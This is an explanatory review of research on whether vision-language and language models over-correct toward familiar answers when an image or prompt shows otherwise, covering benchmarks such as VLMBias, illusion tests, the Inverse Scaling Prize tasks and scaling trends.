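# Do larger vision-language models over-correct more, and is over-correction an emergent property of reasoning?

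## What does it mean for a model to over-correct?

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images, so a user can give it a picture and ask a question about it. Suppose the picture shows a dog with five legs, all in plain view, and the user asks how many legs it has. A person would count them and say five. Many vision-language models answer "four", the usual number for a dog. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models on mammals with an added leg, and only 2.5% of the answers were right.

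A model's prior is what its training makes likely before it uses the evidence in the current input. A model over-corrects when it gives the answer its prior suggests even though the input, which it can read, shows otherwise. A proofreader makes a similar mistake when changing an unusual but correct spelling to the usual one. A counterfactual image shows a familiar thing altered so that the usual answer is wrong. Researchers disagree about whether larger models over-correct more than smaller ones, and about whether over-correction emerges from the ability to reason.

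Researchers have not settled on a name for over-correction. Cheng, Nguyen and Mastropaolo (2026), in *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation*, call it prior bias. Guo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *FADE*, call it language-prior dominance, and Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, call it memory override. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, call it prior override and give the example of a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, which a model may report as a parrot. The terms overlap but are not interchangeable. Guo and colleagues apply theirs to hallucination generally, including cases where a model reports objects that are absent from an ordinary photograph. Sun and colleagues diagnose memory override in some models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, but not in others.

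### How the models are built, and where their priors come from

Most current models have the same three parts, according to the survey *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025). A vision encoder turns small patches of the picture into lists of numbers. A connector converts those lists into the format in which a language model receives words. A language model, called the language backbone, then takes the converted patches and the words of the question as one sequence and produces the answer piece by piece. Each piece, whether of image or text, is called a token. In Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba, the connector is a two-layer network that merges each two-by-two block of visual features into a single token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

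Vankadaru and DuTell compared eleven open models that use eight ways of bringing an image into the language model, one of which has no vision encoder. When the image and the prior disagreed, each model gave the answer that matched its prior in between 18% and 36% of cases, so over-correction is not limited to one design.

The backbone is the most likely source of the prior. Developers usually train it on a large amount of text before they attach a vision encoder, and that text contains many facts about how things look, such as that chickens have two legs and the American flag has fifty stars. Other developers train on text and images together from the start, so the model can learn the same expectation from both. A prior can also be the memory of one particular picture. *Mandela-Bench* (2026) uses manipulated versions of famous photographs, film stills and paintings, and models sometimes judge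 an altered image to be authentic, apparently because they recognise the scene and answer from their memory of the original.

Researchers can check whether a model holds a given prior by asking the question without the image, as Vankadaru and DuTell did. They counted an item as a conflict for a model only if the model favoured the expected answer in this test, which left 391 to 425 of the 500 items in their main set, depending on the model. Without such a check, a wrong answer about a strange picture may have nothing to do with the model's prior.

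A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical values set during training. A model family is a group of models released under one name in several sizes, usually with a similar design and training recipe. Models within a family therefore tend to differ in fewer other ways than unrelated models do. If over-correction rose with size within a family, it would be a case of inverse scaling, in which performance gets worse as models get larger. Size can be ambiguous for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its parameters for each token and so has both a total size and a smaller active size. Qwen3-VL comes in four ordinary ("dense") sizes from 2 to 32 billion parameters and two mixture-of-experts versions, the larger with 235 billion in total and 22 billion active. The Gemma 4 family has a version with 26 billion parameters in total and 3.8 billion active, according to the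 *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). That version is larger than the family's dense 12-billion model if ranked by total size, but smaller than even the dense 4.5-billion model if ranked by active size. The 12-billion model is also the only one in the family without a vision encoder, so size is not always the only difference between models in a family.

Gemma 4 also has a thinking mode, in which the model writes a reasoning trace before it answers. A reasoning trace is text in which a model works step by step towards an answer, because of its prompt or its training. For the dog, the model might list the legs one at a time, or it might start by writing that dogs have four.

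### When relying on a prior is a mistake

A prior is useful. Pictures are often dark, cropped or blurred, and a model that ignored everything it knew about dogs would do badly on most photographs of dogs. So a standard is needed for how far the prior should count, and probability theory supplies one in Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how many times more probable one answer is than another before anyone looks at the picture. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable this picture would be if the first answer were true than if the second were. Multiplying them gives the posterior odds, the odds after looking.

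In a hypothetical example, the odds before looking at a picture of a dog are 999 to 1 that it has four legs rather than five. The picture is 10,000 times more likely if the dog has five legs. Multiplying the prior odds for five, 1 to 999, by 10,000 gives 10,000 to 999, or about 10 to 1. The right answer is therefore "five", with a probability of about 91%, even though the prior for four was strong and reasonable. If the picture were blurred so that it was only 100 times more likely under five legs, the odds would be about 10 to 1 for four, and "four" would be the sensible answer even if the dog really had five legs.

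Over-correction is an error in how the model weights the picture against the prior. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the multiplication becomes addition, and the clear picture contributes 4 units towards "five" while the prior contributes 3 towards "four". A model that counted only 70% of the visual evidence would have 2.8 units against 3, and would answer "four". With these numbers, the model would make this error if it gave the picture a weight below about 75% or the prior a weight above about 133%.

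Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, turned this idea into a measurement, borrowing from research on how people combine what they see with what they hear or feel. They gave four open models 2,765 questions, each with an image and a text passage that supported different answers, and degraded the image and the passage by separate amounts. Their formula for a model's preference, in log-odds, is

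preference = β<sub>T</sub>e<sub>T</sub> + β<sub>V</sub>e<sub>V</sub> + π<sub>0</sub>

where e<sub>T</sub> and e<sub>V</sub> are the evidence from text and image, which the researchers estimate by showing the model one of them at a time, π<sub>0</sub> is the prior, and the two β's are weights. A calibrated observer has both weights equal to 1. With the weights fixed there, the formula accounted for 48% to 72% of the variance in the models' preferences; with weights fitted to each model, it accounted for 69% to 86%. So the models do something close to adding up evidence, with weights that are off. The best version of the formula leaves the weight on the prior at 1, however, and the study is mostly about text against image.

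Vankadaru and DuTell's tests are closer to the five-legged dog example, because only the image and the prior compete in them. Blurrier images and stronger priors each made the models more likely to give the answer the prior favored, and the two effects added in log-odds, as Bayes' rule predicts. Both effects were clear in ten of the eleven models but small, together explaining 3% to 10% of the variation between items. The researchers fitted the weights without a calibrated observer to compare them with, so the result doesn't show whether the models overweight their priors or weight them about right.

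The standard is hard to apply because the correct prior is itself arguable. Far fewer than one in a thousand real dogs have five legs, but five-legged dogs are probably more common among pictures shown to a model with a question about legs. Test designers mostly avoid this problem by using pictures clear enough to outweigh any sensible prior. Vo and colleagues, for example, checked their generated images of animals by hand and kept those that plainly showed the extra leg.

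### Errors that resemble over-correction

A model that cannot make out the fifth leg will also answer "four". It should, under the odds rule, because a picture it cannot read has a likelihood ratio near 1, so the answer depends almost entirely on the prior. Failing to see the leg and overweighting the prior can therefore produce the same answer. A common measure, the bias rate, is the share of answers that match the familiar but wrong answer fixed in advance. It separates "four" from scattered miscounts like "three" or "seven", but it cannot separate the two failures.

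Cheng and colleagues deal with this by adding a condition in which there is no prior to follow. They use UML class diagrams, in which software engineers draw categories as boxes and relations between them as arrows. One version correctly shows an elephant as a kind of mammal, and the other reverses the arrow. The conflict gap is accuracy when image and prior agree minus accuracy when they disagree, and it averaged about 28 percentage points across ten models. The researchers then replaced the names with initial letters, so that "Dog" and "Animal" became "D" and "A". If a model misreads the arrow between two letters, it has trouble reading arrows, so its failures on the reversed diagrams are weak evidence of over-correction.

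Both failures appear in reasoning traces. In *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026), a benchmark of visual illusions and anomalies, most errors began with a misperception, and the reasoning that followed only built on it. Other traces closely fit the definition of over-correction. In these, the model wrote down the correct visual detail, expressed doubt about it, and settled on what such things normally look like.

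A false statement in the prompt can also lead a model to contradict the image. Early tests often included one. If an image shows a cat that is smaller than a mouse, a model that answers yes to "Is the mouse smaller than the cat?" may be relying on its knowledge of mice, or may be going along with the question. A question such as "How many legs does this animal have?" doesn't suggest an answer. The problem is larger when the prompt includes a whole passage of false text, and earlier researchers described models as having a "blind faith in text". Barua and colleagues think much of this apparent faith is reasonable, because the passages often supply stronger evidence than the images do.

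*The Illusion of Grounding* (Basavaraj and Chandel, 2026) distinguishes following the text from a prior preference for a concept by pairing items with the roles reversed. One item might have a picture of a horse with a document that mentions a cow, and the other a picture of a cow with a document that mentions a horse. A model that follows the document will answer "cow" and then "horse". A model that answers "horse" both times is following neither source consistently and instead favours horses. Across four open models, this preference for a concept accounted for 28% to 41% of the pairs. For LLaVA-1.6, it was as common as following the text, and a test without the reversed item would have confused the two.

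Optical illusions cause a different confusion. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two identical circles look unequal because large discs surround one and small discs the other. A person who calls them unequal is misled by the picture, not by a memory of the right answer. Models can give the human answer too, but whether they do depends heavily on the question. In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026), two of Anthropic's Claude models gave the illusory answer at most 13% of the time when asked for the physical fact. When asked how the figure looked, they gave it 71% to 89% of the time, even after the prompt had stated the truth. Those answers may simply repeat what people report seeing.

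A model over-corrects when it gives the textbook answer to an illusion that has been changed so that the answer is false. Sun and colleagues tested this by altering classic illusions, for example by making one of the two circles visibly larger. People notice such changes at once. GPT-5 was right on 92% of the original figures but only 4% of the altered ones, where it mostly repeated the answer that fits the famous version. Part of this drop is due to ordinary weak vision, since GPT-5's accuracy also fell, from 97% to 52%, on control figures without the misleading surroundings. That drop is about half as large, and Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to memory. *The Illusion-Illusion* (2024) describes a related mistake, in which three leading models of the time reported illusions in most of a set of images that resembled famous illusions but contained none.

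### Early work

The concern is older than today's models. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) found that in a popular set of questions about photographs, "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of those beginning "What sport is" and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". A program could therefore score well while barely using the image, and existing models did worse once the paper added similar pictures with different answers. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) rearranged the data so that the common answers in training were no longer the common ones in the test, and the best model's accuracy fell from 60% to 36%. In both papers, the priors came from the question set itself. *HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested models with large language backbones, whose priors come from much broader training. It used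 hand-edited charts, maps, posters and illusions, and asked the same question about each version. GPT-4V, the strongest model tested, got every version right for only 31% of the questions.

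## Do current models answer from memory when the picture contradicts it?

Vision-language models released as late as mid-2026 still give the familiar answer to a large share of altered pictures. It is harder to tell how many of those answers are over-correction and how many come from failing to see the change. VLMBias, a benchmark that Vo and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, has an unusually full set of controls for separating the two.

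### The VLMBias test

Vo and colleagues chose subjects with a well-known count or answer and made one small change to each. The questions are neutral. For an animal, the two versions are "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal." The set has 464 distinct pictures, each at three resolutions, for 1,392 images in total.

The researchers drew the flags, boards, illusions and grids with code, but made the animals and logos with image generators, which have priors of their own. When they asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports a similar problem. Only 110 of its 302 generated counting images passed inspection, compared with about 90% of the images with an altered colour or shape, though some were rejected only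 because they were ambiguous or badly drawn. Without human checks, a benchmark could mark "four" as wrong when the dog in the picture does have four legs.

The main test covered five models from the first half of 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five answered every question correctly on 66 unaltered images. On the benchmark's altered images, they averaged 17.05% accuracy, and 75.70% of their answers were the ones that would be correct for the familiar, unaltered version. The best model, o4-mini, scored 20.25%.

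| Subject | Change | Correct | Familiar wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One leg added | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Car and shoe logos | Different number of rings, points or stripes | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| National flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Chess and xiangqi (Chinese chess) pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.3% | 93.5% |
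| Optical illusions | Half unaltered, half with the true answer reversed | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.4% | 43.5% |

The overall average includes some results that don't measure over-correction. Half of the illusions are unaltered, so the familiar answer to them is right. Accuracy on the altered half was 24%. The patterned grids were new designs, so the models had no prior about them from training, and a model that copies the neighbouring cells is using the wrong part of the picture rather than answering from memory. Averaging only the altered versions of familiar things gives an accuracy of about 12%.

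The perfect score on unaltered images shows that the models knew the usual counts, but not that they could count. A model that always answers "four" when asked how many legs a dog has would be right about every ordinary dog.

### Could the models see the change?

People can see the alterations, at least in the animals. Vo and colleagues showed pictures to 78 volunteers for between a fifth of a second and two seconds. The volunteers gave the right number of legs for 94% of the altered animals when they had two seconds and 50% when they had a fifth of a second, compared with 2% for the models.

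A picture that is clear to a person may be unclear to a model, so the researchers also tested whether a model's vision encoder captures the extra leg. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal numbers to find out what information they hold. In LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model, a probe on the vision encoder's output told four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95.26% accuracy. The complete model scored 49.71%, no better than guessing, and answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals.

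The encoder's output therefore contained the information, but the language backbone may not have been able to use it. The same model scored only 65.52% at telling four plain rectangles from five, while a probe scored 99.42%. That task has no familiar answer to recall, so part of the model's trouble was with counting itself. The probe may also have picked up traces that the image generator left when it added a leg. The model's backbone has only half a billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the five models in the main test.

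For those five, the researchers made the subjects less recognisable by cropping the animals to their legs, cutting the logos out of the photographs, and redrawing the flags and boards to look less familiar. Mean accuracy rose by 21.09 points to 38.14%, and the bias rate fell by 40.58 points to 35.12%. This fits over-correction, because the models did better when fewer cues pointed to a dog or an Adidas shoe. Cropping also makes the legs fill more of the picture, which could help a model with weak vision. However, tripling the resolution of the images raised accuracy only from 15.43% to 18.28%, so a lack of fine detail was probably not the main problem.

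When the models stopped giving the familiar answer, they gave the right one only about half the time. The share of other wrong answers rose from about 7% to 27%, which means they often miscounted instead.

Naming the subject gives clearer evidence of over-correction. When the researchers wrote the subject's name above each picture, without changing the picture, mean accuracy fell from 17.05% to 12.56%. They also put the name in the question for two of the models. For o4-mini, this lowered accuracy on the chess pieces from 44% to 16%, and the model gave the standard number, which was wrong here, 84% of the time instead of 54%. It had been able to read many of those boards when the question didn't name the object.

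On legs, however, o4-mini still could not count correctly when given help. Vo and colleagues showed it one labelled four-legged animal and one labelled five-legged animal, and added a hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. Its answers of "four" fell from 97% to 13%, but its accuracy reached only 8%. The same help raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 10% to 61%, although a model could do well by guessing "five" after seeing a five-legged example and a hint that rules out "four". Milder instructions had little effect on any of the five models. Telling them not to assume anything from prior knowledge raised accuracy by 1.87 points on average, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.70.

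Training can make a larger difference. The researchers tested three open models that can mark the position of each object they count, Moondream-2B and two sizes of Molmo, which scored 36.02% on average. When the Molmo models marked each leg before answering, they were right about 83% and 90% of the time on the animals, so software can read these pictures. The comparison is not quite fair to the other models, because Moondream's counting tool returns only a list of points and the researchers took the length of the list as the answer, which leaves little chance for a remembered number to replace the count. Moondream has only 2 billion parameters, so a better score clearly doesn't require a large model. Among the ordinary open models in the study, the larger versions gave the familiar answer more often.

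Models therefore fail in both ways on VLMBias, in proportions that vary by model and subject. The 75.70% bias rate is best read as an upper limit on the rate of over-correction.

### Illusions that are not illusions

The same problem arises with altered illusions, where the questions are about size, length or straightness. *The Illusion-Illusion*, an early test published in December 2024 by Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman, pairs ten famous illusions with look-alikes that lack the trick. For the drawing that people can see as a duck or a rabbit, for instance, the look-alike is an ordinary duck. When Ullman began the question with "In the following visual illusion", GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro treated all or nearly all of the look-alikes as illusions. They also reported illusions in some very simple control images, so close resemblance to a famous figure cannot explain every mistake.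 The test is now mainly of historical interest because its models are at least two years old and it had no human participants.

*Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features* (Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues, 2025) added human participants and fixed answer options. Its dataset, FILM, has 112 images covering 14 types of illusion. They include genuine illusions, fake ones, and control versions without the elements that mislead people.

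In the test's Ebbinghaus example, small black discs surround a red circle on the left, and large black discs surround another on the right. In the genuine illusion, the red circles are equal but the left one looks bigger, while in the fake illusion it really is bigger. Both versions come with the question "Which red circle is bigger?"

| How the model answers | Genuine illusion (circles equal) | Fake illusion (left circle bigger) |
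|---|---|---|
| It compares the circles accurately | Same size | Left |
| The discs mislead it, as they mislead people | Left | Left |
| It recognises the Ebbinghaus illusion and recalls that the circles are equal | Same size | Same size |

A model that answers from memory gets the genuine figure right and the fake one wrong. Even a model that is fooled the way humans are gets the fake one right, because the discs make the left circle look larger and it really is larger.

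GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 mostly behaved as if they were answering from memory. Shinozaki and colleagues asked two questions about each image, one about the facts and one about appearances. GPT-4o answered both correctly for 21 genuine illusions, and Claude did so for 17. On the matching fakes, GPT-4o got the factual question wrong for 18 of 21, and Claude for all 17. People saw only part of the dataset, but their most common answer was right for every fake they saw.

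A model that tends to call any two things equal would produce the same pattern. The control versions, which leave out the discs or their equivalents, help separate the two explanations. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 14% of the figures with those elements and 52% without them, which supports the explanation from memory. Claude improved only from 0% to 12%, so recognising a famous figure explains little of its failure.

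Poor vision doesn't explain Claude's result well either. When asked how these plain figures appeared, Claude chose the correct option every time, but it answered the factual question incorrectly for 88% of them. That question's prompt told the model to answer regardless of how the figure appeared, and this wording may have suggested an illusion.

Four of the five models tested on the illusions in VLMBias scored an average of 87% on the originals and 13% on the altered versions, a drop much like GPT-5's in the study by Sun, Li and colleagues. The fifth, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 43% on the originals and 66% on the altered versions, so it was not giving the textbook answer from memory.

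Newer Claude models appear to use both the picture and their memory. For *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (November 2026), Eiji Watanabe drew 300 new images of 25 illusions and collected 460,800 answers from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Some prompts warned the model, named the illusion or stated the truth before asking how the figure looked.

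Watanabe also reversed the misleading elements, for example by swapping the large and small discs, so that the illusion favoured the other side. With thinking on, Sonnet's answers usually switched sides. Even after the prompt had stated the truth, 85% of the answers that named a side chose the one the illusion favours. A memorised answer that the left circle looks bigger cannot explain this. The model could be applying a memorised rule that small discs make a circle look bigger, but it would still have to detect where the small discs were.

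The evidence that models answer from memory was clearer for a few other figures. In the Kanizsa triangle, notched discs create the impression of a triangle that isn't drawn. When Watanabe turned the notches outwards, which removes the impression, the models still reported a triangle in at least 90% of their answers. They also reported movement in control versions of two patterns that are famous for seeming to move.

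Some of the plain control figures contained a real 10% difference in size, length or brightness. Haiku without thinking identified it 77% of the time, and the other three settings did so at least 99% of the time, so these models do not call everything equal. But the control figures had no misleading surroundings, which made them easier than FILM's fake illusions, and these results do not show whether Sonnet 5.5 would pass those.

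### Results from 2026

GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 30.72% on VLMBias, better than the original five models. Nearly all of the improvement came from a few subjects. It scored 85% on chess pieces but 5% on animals. Grok-4, also newer, scored 17.71%, about the same as the older models.

Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of pictures in *Seeing What Is Actually There*. Their benchmark, PriVE-Bench, includes objects with missing parts, altered fashion logos, everyday things in the wrong colour, and brain scans in which the tumour region comes from a different type of MRI. GPT-5 was right for 78.3% of the original pictures and 46.7% of the altered ones, a conflict gap of 31.6 points. Across all eight models, the gap ranged from 21 to 52 points, and the models gave the familiar wrong answer in 51% to 69% of responses to the altered pictures.

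These figures are not directly comparable with those from VLMBias, because the main prompts in PriVE-Bench describe what is usually true before asking the question. The models also made many mistakes on the unaltered pictures, which suggests that some of the tasks are hard for other reasons.

PriVE-Bench also includes enlarged views of the altered part. With the more helpful of two such views, GPT-5 gained 4.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4 gained 11.8. None of the six open models gained more than half a point, so failing to see small details probably doesn't explain most of their errors.

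*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tests the most recent models, but only on counting. It contains 554 pairs of pictures, such as a rabbit with the usual two ears and the same rabbit with four. The researchers kept most of the counts small because models count less reliably as numbers grow. They tested 16 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna (July 2026) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026), and turned reasoning off for the main test.

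The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The models gave the familiar count for 39.1% of the altered pictures and some other wrong number for 11.4%. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score of any model on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but only 47.5% on altered ones. Two open models did better on the altered pictures, with Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) scoring 64.6% and Qwen3.8 (27 billion parameters) scoring 62.1%.

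Models scored 17% on VLMBias and about 50% on CounterCount, but the tests differ too much for the higher score to show progress. CounterCount's edits are often larger, such as a giraffe with five heads, and its main questions offer four options. The options are probably not the main reason for the higher scores, since models still averaged 46.8% when they had to supply the number themselves. The type of edit matters more, as models gave the familiar count in about two thirds of cases when a part was missing and in 22% to 36% when there were extra parts.

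Alzahrani and colleagues also ran a variant of VLMBias's background test that did not enlarge the important part. They kept the ears or legs sharp and blurred everything else. Accuracy rose by 4.3 points, much less than the 21 points in VLMBias. The models and pictures were different, and a sharp paw or feather can still reveal which animal it is. Even so, the smaller gain suggests that some of the improvement in VLMBias came from simpler pictures and larger details.

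The two studies also differ on the effect of names. Replacing a word like "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference in CounterCount, whereas adding names lowered accuracy in VLMBias. One possible reason is that a model can recognize a parrot from its picture and recall the usual number without being given the word.

A warning that some images were digitally altered raised the models' average to 53.8%, while people, who were already counting, stayed at about 98%. CounterCount does not cover models released since, including Claude Sonnet 5.5. It also provides little evidence of how the mid-2026 models perform when they reason before answering, because it tested this with only four of the open ones, where reasoning added 3.8 points on average.

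## Do larger models also over-correct text they are asked to copy?

The earliest evidence on size comes from text-only language models. In tests from 2022 and 2023, larger models were usually worse than small ones at copying a sentence with its mistakes left in, although accuracy partly recovered in some of the very largest. These models were not reading the sentence from an image, so weak vision can't explain why they corrected it.

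### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which language models do worse as they get larger. Eleven of the 99 submissions won third prizes. The organisers gave no first or second prizes, partly because the entries did not show convincingly enough that the failures would matter in practice.

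The organisers attributed the results on four of the winning tasks to strong priors. They suggested that larger models rely more on their training when it conflicts with the prompt. One of these tasks, Prompt Injection, is less closely related to over-correction because it tests whether a model obeys instructions hidden in a text. The other three offer a choice between the answer the prompt calls for and a more familiar one.

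| Task | Example | Correct | Familiar but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat "We suspect that larger language models will follow prios over directions." | prios | priors |
| Memo Trap | Starting from "Absence makes the heart grow", write a quote that ends in "heavy" | heavy | fonder |
| Redefine | Redefine π as 462, then give the first digit of π | 4 | 3 |

The prompt for Resisting Correction also includes two ordinary sentences with perfect copies, and the third copy up to the odd word. In all of these tasks, the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the two options and took the more probable one as its answer, so guessing would score 50%. Crowd workers who checked a sample of each task agreed with every intended answer.

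The contest covered OpenAI's GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion parameters), Meta's OPT (125 million to 175 billion) and a set of unreleased Anthropic models (1.6 million to 52 billion). DeepMind also ran the tasks on Gopher (44 million to 280 billion) and Chinchilla (400 million to 70 billion). McKenzie and colleagues plotted accuracy against training compute, the amount of calculation used to train each model, which rises with size within each model family.

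On Resisting Correction, small models usually copied the unusual word, and larger ones corrected it more often. Accuracy rose again in the largest models of some families, but Chinchilla was the only family whose largest model beat its smallest. Accuracy fell more steeply with size in the versions of GPT-3 and the Anthropic models that had extra training to make them more helpful. This is surprising because such training is meant to make models better at following instructions.

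In most model families, accuracy on Memo Trap fell steadily as the models got larger. GPT-4, whose size OpenAI has not published, did worse than every GPT-3 model. The curves for Redefine were noisier, but the largest model in every family did worse than the smallest, and more than half of the families ended at or below chance.

### Larger models partly recovered

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) ran the eleven tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest has 540 billion parameters and took about five times as much compute to train as any model in the original contest. Six tasks now showed U-shaped scaling, in which performance falls as models get larger and then rises again. Performance improved with size throughout on one task and kept getting worse on the other four.

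The researchers then repeated the tests with one worked example in the prompt. The table shows PaLM's percent accuracy on the three copying and redefinition tasks.

| Task | Prompt | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Original | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 |
| Resisting Correction | With example | 95.2 | 90.9 | 96.6 | 98.4 |
| Memo Trap | Original | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
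| Memo Trap | With example | 55.9 | 38.3 | 44.1 | 57.8 |
| Redefine | Original | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| Redefine | With example | 64.8 | 68.2 | 67.1 | 69.1 |

With the original prompts, Resisting Correction and Memo Trap count as U-shaped, but the largest model did worse than the smallest on both. McKenzie and colleagues pointed this out, and Wei and colleagues also warned that a U-shaped curve doesn't mean a task is solved.

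Google trained the 1-billion-parameter model on 40 billion tokens of text and the other three on 780 billion, so differences between the smallest model and the rest are hard to attribute to size alone. Among the other three, accuracy on Resisting Correction rises with size, from 72.8% to 82.7%, while accuracy on Redefine still falls.

The smallest model's 92.6% on Resisting Correction shows that it could copy an odd word, but its 54.6% on Memo Trap is close to guessing. A model that hasn't memorized a saying has no familiar ending to avoid. Some of the decline on Memo Trap may therefore come from larger models having memorized more sayings, rather than from losing an ability that small models have.

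Wei and colleagues tentatively suggest that the U shape arises because each task contains an easier "distractor" task, such as finishing a sentence in the most likely way. In their account, small models can do neither task and score near chance, medium-sized models can do only the distractor, and large models can ignore the distractor and do the real task. The explanation fits Memo Trap better than Resisting Correction, where the smallest model was already right 93% of the time.

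The worked example removed the inverse trend from the four tasks on which PaLM had still been getting worse with size. Three became U-shaped, and Redefine became roughly flat. The largest model gained 25 points on Redefine and almost 16 on Resisting Correction. It could evidently override its prior in many of the cases it had failed, once an example made the task clear.

However, the result depended on which example the model saw. In the main test, each question came with a different example chosen at random. When Wei and colleagues used the same example for every question, accuracy again fell with model size on one of the four tasks, which asks the model to break a repeating pattern. McKenzie and colleagues tried up to 72 examples on other model families. The examples raised the Anthropic models' scores on Memo Trap and Gopher's scores on Redefine at every size, but accuracy still declined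 with size among the larger models.

### Can an inverse trend be projected to larger models?

The PaLM results show that such projections are unreliable, even within one family. Each PaLM model is roughly eight times the size of the next smaller one. Accuracy on Redefine fell by about 7 points at the first step and 8 at the second, so a simple projection would put the largest model at about 49%. It scored 44.1%, so the projection would have been right about the direction but too high. For Memo Trap, projecting from the first three scores would give a further decline or a levelling off at about 31%, but accuracy rose to 40.2%.

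An inverse trend does not necessarily reverse as models get larger. GPT-4's poor score on Memo Trap is a counterexample if GPT-4 counts as a larger relative of GPT-3. On Prompt Injection, several families first improved with size and then got worse. The same caution applies to inverse trends on image benchmarks, especially when a model family has only two or three sizes.

The amount of training matters too. In *Emergent Inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) tested Pythia, a family of open models, at different points during training. The 12-billion-parameter model got worse at Memo Trap as training went on, and larger models declined more than smaller ones, although scaling was positive overall. This fits the strong-priors explanation, because a model that trains longer has more chances to memorise common phrases. It also means two models of the same size can differ in how much they over-correct.

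### Later tests of copying

These models are now old, and later work on the prize tasks has varied how long models reason rather than their size. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on nine of the tasks. All three did better on Resisting Correction with more reasoning. On Memo Trap, the two OpenAI models improved, but Claude did worse when it reasoned than when it answered directly. On Redefine, Claude improved and the other two barely changed. The developers have not published the sizes of these models, so the results cannot extend the earlier curves.

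Models still make mistakes when they copy ordinary text. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to find and reproduce passages from contracts, scientific articles and code, as well as random strings of characters. The two main types of error were replacing part of the passage with something plausible but wrong and copying past the end of the passage. Only the first resembles over-correction. When Qwen3-8B substituted a wrong token, the correct one was usually only slightly less probable.

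Zhang and colleagues report that these failures occur across model families and sizes, but their main experiments used only Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and a Ministral model with 8 billion. That range is too narrow to show a trend. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) gives figures from a study of the same two types of error that covered stronger models. The best, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, copied contract passages exactly in 56.03% of cases, compared with 33.33% for the much weaker GPT-4.1-nano. Any mistake counts as a failure in these figures, so the rate of over-correction could be much lower than the overall failure rate.

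### Contextual entrainment

In *Better and Worse with Scale* (Findings of the ACL 2026), Kukreja, Sah and colleagues show that larger models do not simply pay less attention to their prompts, although the prize tasks might suggest that they do. They measured contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to favour a word because it has just appeared in the prompt.

The researchers asked models to complete factual statements such as "The capital of Germany is", and placed a short text in front. They then measured how much the text raised the model's score for a wrong answer that it contained:

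boost = logit(word with the text) − logit(word without the text)

A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting its scores into probabilities. Kukreja and colleagues fitted the boost to a power law, aN<sup>b</sup>, where N is the number of parameters. If b is negative, the boost shrinks as models grow. The table shows what their fits for Cerebras-GPT models imply for a tenfold increase in size.

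| Text before the question | Wrong answer | b | Change in boost when size rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| False: "The capital of Germany is Munich." | Munich | −0.330 | Falls by 53% |
| Related: "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." | Paris | −0.135 | Falls by 27% |
| Irrelevant: "The water is warm." | warm | +0.091 | Rises by 23% |
| Random: "Calculator." | Calculator | +0.217 | Rises by 65% |

Larger models were therefore better at ignoring false statements and worse at ignoring random words. From the smallest Cerebras-GPT model (111 million parameters) to the largest (13 billion), the average boost from false statements fell from 9.69 to 2.30 logits, while the boost from random words rose from 0.82 to 1.97. The Pythia family showed the same pattern up to 12 billion parameters. An April version of the paper gives the smallest Pythia size as 410 million, but the abstract Kukreja and colleagues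 published in July gives 14 million.

The improvement in this study is closely related to the failure in Redefine. The prompts here did not instruct the models to accept that Munich is the capital of Germany, so favouring Berlin was correct. In Redefine, the prompt instructs the model to accept a new value for π, so the usual value is wrong. A model that relies more on its own knowledge when a text conflicts with it would do better on the first task and worse on the second.

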